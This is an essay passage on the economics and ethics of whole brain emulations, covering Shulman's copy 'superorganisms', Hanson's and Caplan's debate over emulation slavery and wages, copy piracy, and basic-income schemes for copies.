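So far the comparison has been between a central authority and a world of many competitors, but Carl Shulman doubts that free copying would leave many competitors. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

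Such a group would have several economic advantages. It could start all its spurs from a file saved when an emulation was most alert. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best student as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could test changes to the emulation software the same way, even though most changes would probably cause mental illness or impairment. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would object to all this.

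When wages are near subsistence, an advantage of even 5 per cent would let the group outbid independent emulations for hardware. Its members could also agree to limit their copying, which would keep their wages up without help from the law and give them money to pay for more experiments.

Shulman does not think emulations would need to be very strange to accept such an arrangement. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. A slightly smaller share thought she dies. Some emulations might think deletion was death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Even a selfish original might want her copies to care about one another, since she cares about all of them as her future selves. Only a few suitable people would be needed, because each could found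 a large group of copies.

The argument extends from companies to countries. National rules might suppress superorganisms, but a country that allowed them could grow much faster than the rest and then disarm its rivals. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack but certain to lose 90 per cent of its own people in the retaliation. Such losses would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism might regard them as little worse than the routine deletion of its members. If its population could grow at 300 per cent a year, it would recover its old numbers in about nine months.

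A superorganism would also be well suited to governing. A state could copy one trusted officer billions of times to staff its army and police, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its loyalty drifted. Shulman mentions that there could be one such copy for every other resident. If the hardware cost $1,500 a year, an invented figure, watching each human this way would cost a rich country very little. He notes that this power could protect a liberal democracy or maintain a permanent tyranny.

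### Does Hanson's reply succeed?

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agrees that copies with the same training would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, but he sees no reason for them to form a worldwide organisation. People in a team often share values much more closely than people in a nation do, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Copies doing different jobs would also adapt to them in different ways, and there might be no way to merge what they had learned. A group that kept resetting everyone to one version would lose these adaptations and innovate less.

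Hanson adds that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits Shulman describes. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. Companies could then use short-lived copies without belonging to a single group with a single purpose.

His reply is fairly strong against the idea that one family of copies would run the whole economy, since an economy needs many skills and constant innovation, but weaker against the idea that one family could staff a police force. Police officers who do a narrow job for a few hours have little need to innovate, and a dictator would value their uniformity. A ruler with such a force might dominate a country without interfering in its markets.

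Hanson's reply also does not remove the danger in the overtaking example, because the fast-growing region could contain thousands of independent companies and still have one government. If every country allowed copying at the same time, none would gain an advantage from looser rules. One might still pull ahead because it had better hardware or more suitable emulations, and in the worst case it would become a singleton that nobody had planned. The critics can therefore say that free copying is more likely than a copy limit to leave several powers in the world, but not that it is certain to.

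Shulman also describes how copies could make agreements easier to enforce. Two countries that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams of copies that each side had chosen and tested. The inspectors would examine everything, send only short public messages and be regularly reset to a saved state, so that they forgot any secrets. Each member could raise the alarm independently if the others tried to cheat. This would partly answer the privacy complaint, since an inspector could read an emulated lawyer's memories, report only that she was licensed and then forget the rest.

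It would not settle who decided what counted as a violation. The enforcers would also have to make and delete vast numbers of copies themselves, even though their job would be to limit copying, and this would be a grave wrong if deletion is death. Shulman thinks that such teams could produce a global singleton if they linked enough superorganisms together.

He concludes that we might do best to shape the character of the first emulations through careful selection and testing, so that any groups they later formed would be more benevolent. Whoever chose the first people to scan would have enormous influence over the future, whether or not anyone limited copying afterwards.

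## Could weaker rules leave emulations worse off than no rules?

A country that could not enforce a worldwide copy limit might still pass a minimum wage, ban copying within its borders or promise every emulation an income. Hanson argues that a minimum wage could lead to slavery, and Bostrom argues that an income guarantee could run out of money. Hanson would therefore let wages fall, while Bostrom would restrict copying.

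### Why a wage floor might make slavery pay

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson begins with the economist Paul Krugman's explanation of Russian serfdom. Krugman argues that enslaving someone is pointless unless a free worker's wage is well above the cost of feeding, housing and clothing him. By 1300 Europe was so crowded, and labour so cheap, that serfdom had largely disappeared. Russia was different in the sixteenth century because gunpowder had made the steppe nomads less dangerous and opened rich land to settlers. Workers became scarce, and instead of outbidding one another for peasants, landowners bound them to the land.

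Hanson thinks a minimum wage for emulations could have a similar effect. In his example of copies that cost $10 a year and earn $100, anyone who can force a copy to work for nothing could keep the $90 difference. He fears that people would copy ordinary emulations against their will onto secret computers and torture them into working. He would let wages fall until little of that profit is left. He makes the same argument against limits on copying, which also keep pay above cost.

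The economist Evsey Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, worked out when an owner gains by freeing a slave. The owner does so only if

*P*(free) − *P*(slave) > *W*(free) − *W*(slave),

where *P* is what each kind of worker produces, *W*(free) is the free worker's wage and *W*(slave) is the cost of keeping a slave. As a society becomes Malthusian, the right-hand side shrinks to almost nothing. Slaves then become "free provided they stay poor".

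Some invented figures show how high a wage floor would have to be to make slavery profitable. Suppose a slave does 70 per cent as much work as a free copy and costs its owner $30 a year, with $10 each for running, hiding and guarding it. With a wage floor of $100 a year, the slave's work is worth $70 and the owner makes $40. If competition instead brings the price of a free copy's work down to $12, the slave's work is worth $8.40 and the owner loses $21.60. On these figures, slavery is profitable only when the floor is above about $43, more than four times the cost of running a copy.

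With the $100 floor, a government could also remove the profit by punishing owners. If it caught 1 owner in 100 each year, a fine of $4,000 per slave would cancel the $40 gain.

A dishonest employer might not need slaves. Many emulations would be out of work under the $100 floor, and some would secretly accept $15. A volunteer does a full day's work without a guard, so after paying the $15 wage and $10 to hide the volunteer, the employer would make $75, almost twice the profit from a slave. A high wage floor might therefore produce a large black market in willing workers before it produced much slavery. But a volunteer on a hidden computer may have no way to leave if the employer stops paying.

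In 1994, Hanson preferred a tax on copies to a ban, but his argument also applies to that tax. Hidden copies would not pay it, so a heavy tax would reward hiding copies, much as a high minimum wage would.

### What serfdom shows

Russian history supports Hanson less than the comparison suggests, because the Russian state itself enslaved the peasants. Domar argues that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can't all exist together. If land is plentiful and peasants can move, they farm for themselves or demand nearly everything they produce. The Russian government wanted a class of landowners who would serve in its wars, so it took away the peasants' right to move. Domar writes that without such action, plentiful land leads to free farmers. A government that set a minimum wage for emulations and prosecuted slave owners would be doing nearly the opposite.

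Domar also admits that England after the Black Death does not fit his theory. The plague made labour scarce, but serfdom did not return. He suggests that the landowners who had lost the most peasants wanted workers to be free to move, so landowners as a group could not unite behind a ban on movement.

Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, provide better evidence from Bohemia, where serfdom was already legal. They studied more than 11,000 villages in 1757 and found that landlords extracted more forced labour where workers were scarcer relative to land, though the effect was modest. Weak towns, which gave serfs few other places to work, also seem to have mattered. High wages probably do increase the temptation to coerce people, but it also matters where else workers can go.

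### Would low wages make the copies free?

One reader of Hanson's post objected that a worker is already a slave if someone will kill him for stopping. If the owner of the hardware deletes any emulation that refuses to work, paying it a wage makes little difference. The reader thought a lazy man who starves in the wilderness is different, because no other person kills him.

The distinction is less clear for a copy that rents its computer. A landlord who evicts a tenant in winter is not usually a slave owner, even if the tenant has nowhere to go. But the hardware's owner can evict a copy without deleting it. Storing an idle mind probably costs far less than running it, so a law could require the owner to keep the file and let the copy look for another employer. That would make the threat of deletion much weaker.

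Another reader argued that slavery and torture are separate problems. If the threat of pain makes emulations work better than the promise of continued life does, free emulations who accept painful incentives will outcompete those who refuse. If it does not, a slave owner has no reason to use pain either, and will instead threaten to delete anyone who works too slowly.

This is a good objection to relying on low wages alone. At near-subsistence pay, a copy might sign a contract that punished every mistake because the alternative was to stop running. A right to quit would help, since the copy could leave if the punishment was worse than it expected. But employers would still prefer emulations who never quit. If painful incentives raised output, only a rule against them would reliably protect emulations who wanted to avoid them.

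### Caplan's slave economy

Caplan expects most emulations to be slaves in effect, with or without a minimum wage. He argues that most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and how the copies lived. With no moral or legal barrier, they would choose whatever paid best, even if that meant slavery.

Owners have sometimes rewarded slaves because they could not tell how much work a slave could do. Caplan thinks copying would remove this reason to treat emulations well. An owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, record what they achieved and demand the same from every other copy on pain of torture. Because he doubts emulations would be conscious, he calls this a great outcome for humans.

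Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubts that an owner could learn so much from the test. If emulations run about a thousand times faster than humans, an owner who checks on them once a day is checking once every three or four years of their time. Jobs can change a lot in that time, so the test results may no longer apply. The owner could use fast emulations as overseers, but someone would then have to check the overseers.

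In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson replies that slavery comes in several forms. Full control, backed by frequent pain, may have suited rowing a galley or picking cotton, but owners gave more freedom, and sometimes a share of the earnings, to slaves whose work needed judgement. Hanson expects most emulations to do complex jobs, for which full control is inefficient. He thinks an investor could get most of the benefit by lending a worker money and letting them choose their own job. The first emulations would also be successful volunteers in a world that bans slavery.

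Robin Hanson's history is less reliable than his point about complex work. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, complains that Hanson reviewed the literature too quickly and that some of his statements are wrong. For example, Hanson puts slaves at about 10 per cent of the population in the American South, but the 1860 census counted almost 4 million slaves among about 12 million people in the slave states, about a third.

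Debt may also be less benign than Hanson suggests. He himself notes that most slavery today is debt bondage. Suppose a copy owes $100 at 10 per cent interest and earns $5 a year more than it costs to run. The interest is $10 a year, so the debt grows even if the copy spends nothing on itself. Low wages make this trap more likely, but a bankruptcy law would address it more directly than a minimum wage.

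Caplan and Hanson agree on more than their tone implies. Caplan (2016) says workers' credible threat to quit greatly affects how much of the income they keep. In Hanson's example, that threat is worth up to $90 a year when the wage is $100, but only $2 when it is $12. They disagree mainly about whether owners would give up control when keeping it gained them so little. Caplan thinks docile slaves would be especially profitable because owners wouldn't have to spend money frightening them. Hanson answers in *My Caplan Turing Test* that extreme docility would make them worse at work that needs creativity or initiative.

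Hanson concedes that emulations are more vulnerable than human slaves were in one respect. If the law allowed slavery and somebody enslaved even one productive emulation, its copies could fill every job for which slavery was efficient. A reader of Hanson's post adds that an owner could punish one emulation severely until it obeyed, then copy it and only pretend that the punishment would continue. Suppose punishing the first emulation cost $1 million, or $1 per copy if the owner made a million copies. If this replaced the $10 spent on guarding each slave in the earlier example, slavery would be profitable whenever the wage was above $30.

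None of this is an argument for fewer rules. Caplan predicts slavery where neither law nor morality prevents it, and Hanson's more hopeful forecast assumes a world whose laws forbid slavery. Both forecasts therefore give an advocate of restriction reason to secure emulations' legal rights before setting their wages.

### Pirated copies and outlawed copies

Hanson raised the danger of theft in Extropy, before he wrote about minimum wages. If pirates stole a single copy of an emulation, millions of copies could end up "tortured into working as slaves" in hidden places. Torture would leave no direct physical evidence. He expected emulations to be somewhat paranoid about security, and some might prefer physical bodies with skulls that destroyed their contents if anyone broke in.

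Piracy could happen even with no limit on copying, but a ban might make its victims worse off. A ban would make labour scarcer, so a pirated copy would earn its captor more. If the police delete illegal copies, the copy could also have nobody to turn to, because it would have as much reason to fear them as its captor.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model (*The Economics of Labor Coercion*, 2011), a shortage of workers increases coercion only if it raises the price of what they produce by more than it improves their alternatives to the coerced job. An outlawed copy's alternative is deletion, so the shortage makes the copy more valuable to its captor without improving that alternative. If the law instead freed the copy and let it take a job at the higher wage, the same shortage would give it a strong reason to escape.

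A ban on copying could therefore punish whoever made an illegal copy and give the copy full legal protection. That protection would also make large criminal operations harder to hide. Suppose each captive independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of getting a message to the police. An owner with a million captives would have a 99.995 per cent chance of exposure within a year. The chances would not be independent if the captives were identical and the same lock held them all, but the captor would still have to keep a great many people silent.

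People might exploit this protection by illegally copying themselves so that the copies could claim legal status. The government could reduce the problem by making whoever ordered a copy pay for it, or by deducting it from their future allowance.

Someone would have to search for pirated copies even if anyone could copy themselves freely. Hanson's remedy reduces the profit on each slave, but it would not stop a sadist or a criminal who wanted an expert's secrets. A society that took emulated slavery seriously would already need some way to inspect computers, so a copy limit would add less intrusion than it would if there were otherwise no inspection.

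### An income for every copy

A government could avoid much of the problem with wage floors by taxing land or capital and paying the money to emulations. The payments would raise their incomes without making their labour more expensive to legal employers. But every new copy could claim payments too, so Bostrom expects such a scheme to go bankrupt if copying is unlimited.

Suppose a fund pays out $1 million a month, divided equally among 1,000 emulations, so each receives $1,000. If the population doubles every month, there are 1,024,000 emulations after ten months and each receives 98 cents. If the government had instead promised each emulation $1,000 a month, its monthly bill would have risen from $1 million to just over $1 billion. Economic growth would help very little, since each emulation would receive only $1.74 after ten months even if the fund doubled in size every year.

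The population might stop growing sooner. If a copy costs $10 a month to run and has no other income, the fund can support 100,000 copies, and the population would reach that number in just under seven months. Copies who also worked could keep multiplying, and the payment would let them accept even lower wages, so much of the benefit might go to employers.

This failure is a reason for more restriction, since the guarantee could last if the government also limited the number of claimants. That limit would bring back the higher wages that worry Hanson, unless it allowed enough copies to keep pay close to the cost of running one. An advocate of both the guarantee and the limit would therefore also need protection against slavery.

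### Rights for a whole family of copies

Another way to keep the cost fixed is to give votes and a basic income to each family of copies instead of to each copy. The commenter on *Superintelligence 18* who proposed this would also let each family run its own affairs.

This would protect the fund but not necessarily the copies. Suppose 100 families each receive $1 million a year. Ninety-nine of them have ten members each, so every member has $100,000. The last has a million members with $1 each. The average family still receives $1 million, but 99.9 per cent of all emulations are very poor, and they have 1 per cent of the votes. Counting votes by copy would avoid this, but it would let a family win elections by making more copies.

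The proposal would also let a family delete members it could no longer afford. Another commenter asked how the law could then forbid abuse, since a relative who is allowed to delete someone can threaten to do it. An emulation might also agree, before copying itself, that one copy would suffer so that the other could benefit. The law would need to specify whether the copy who suffered could complain.

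An earlier commenter in the thread suggested that such arrangements might be fair, because the victim and the oppressor were the same person until they separated. On this view, an emulation whose copies enslave it must be the kind of person who would have enslaved them. Even if that is true, it is a poor reason to withhold protection. The victim may have done nothing wrong, and we do not let people assault a man because he would have done the same in their place.

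Leaving the family would be difficult too. Copies range from exact duplicates to people who resemble the original no more than a child resembles a parent, so any rule about which copies may leave would be partly arbitrary. The proposer suggested an agency like child protective services, which could move abused copies to foster families. If more copies wanted to found their own families than the yearly quota allowed, some could wait in a slowed or suspended state, but a place in a queue would do little to protect a copy whose relatives are mistreating her.

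The quota is needed only because each new family would receive a full share of votes and income. If a copy who left took just her fraction of the old family's share, any number could leave without increasing the government's costs. A member of the family of a million would leave with $1 a year and would need a job immediately. She would also need a court that could hear her case before her relatives deleted her, so the family could no longer fully control its own affairs.
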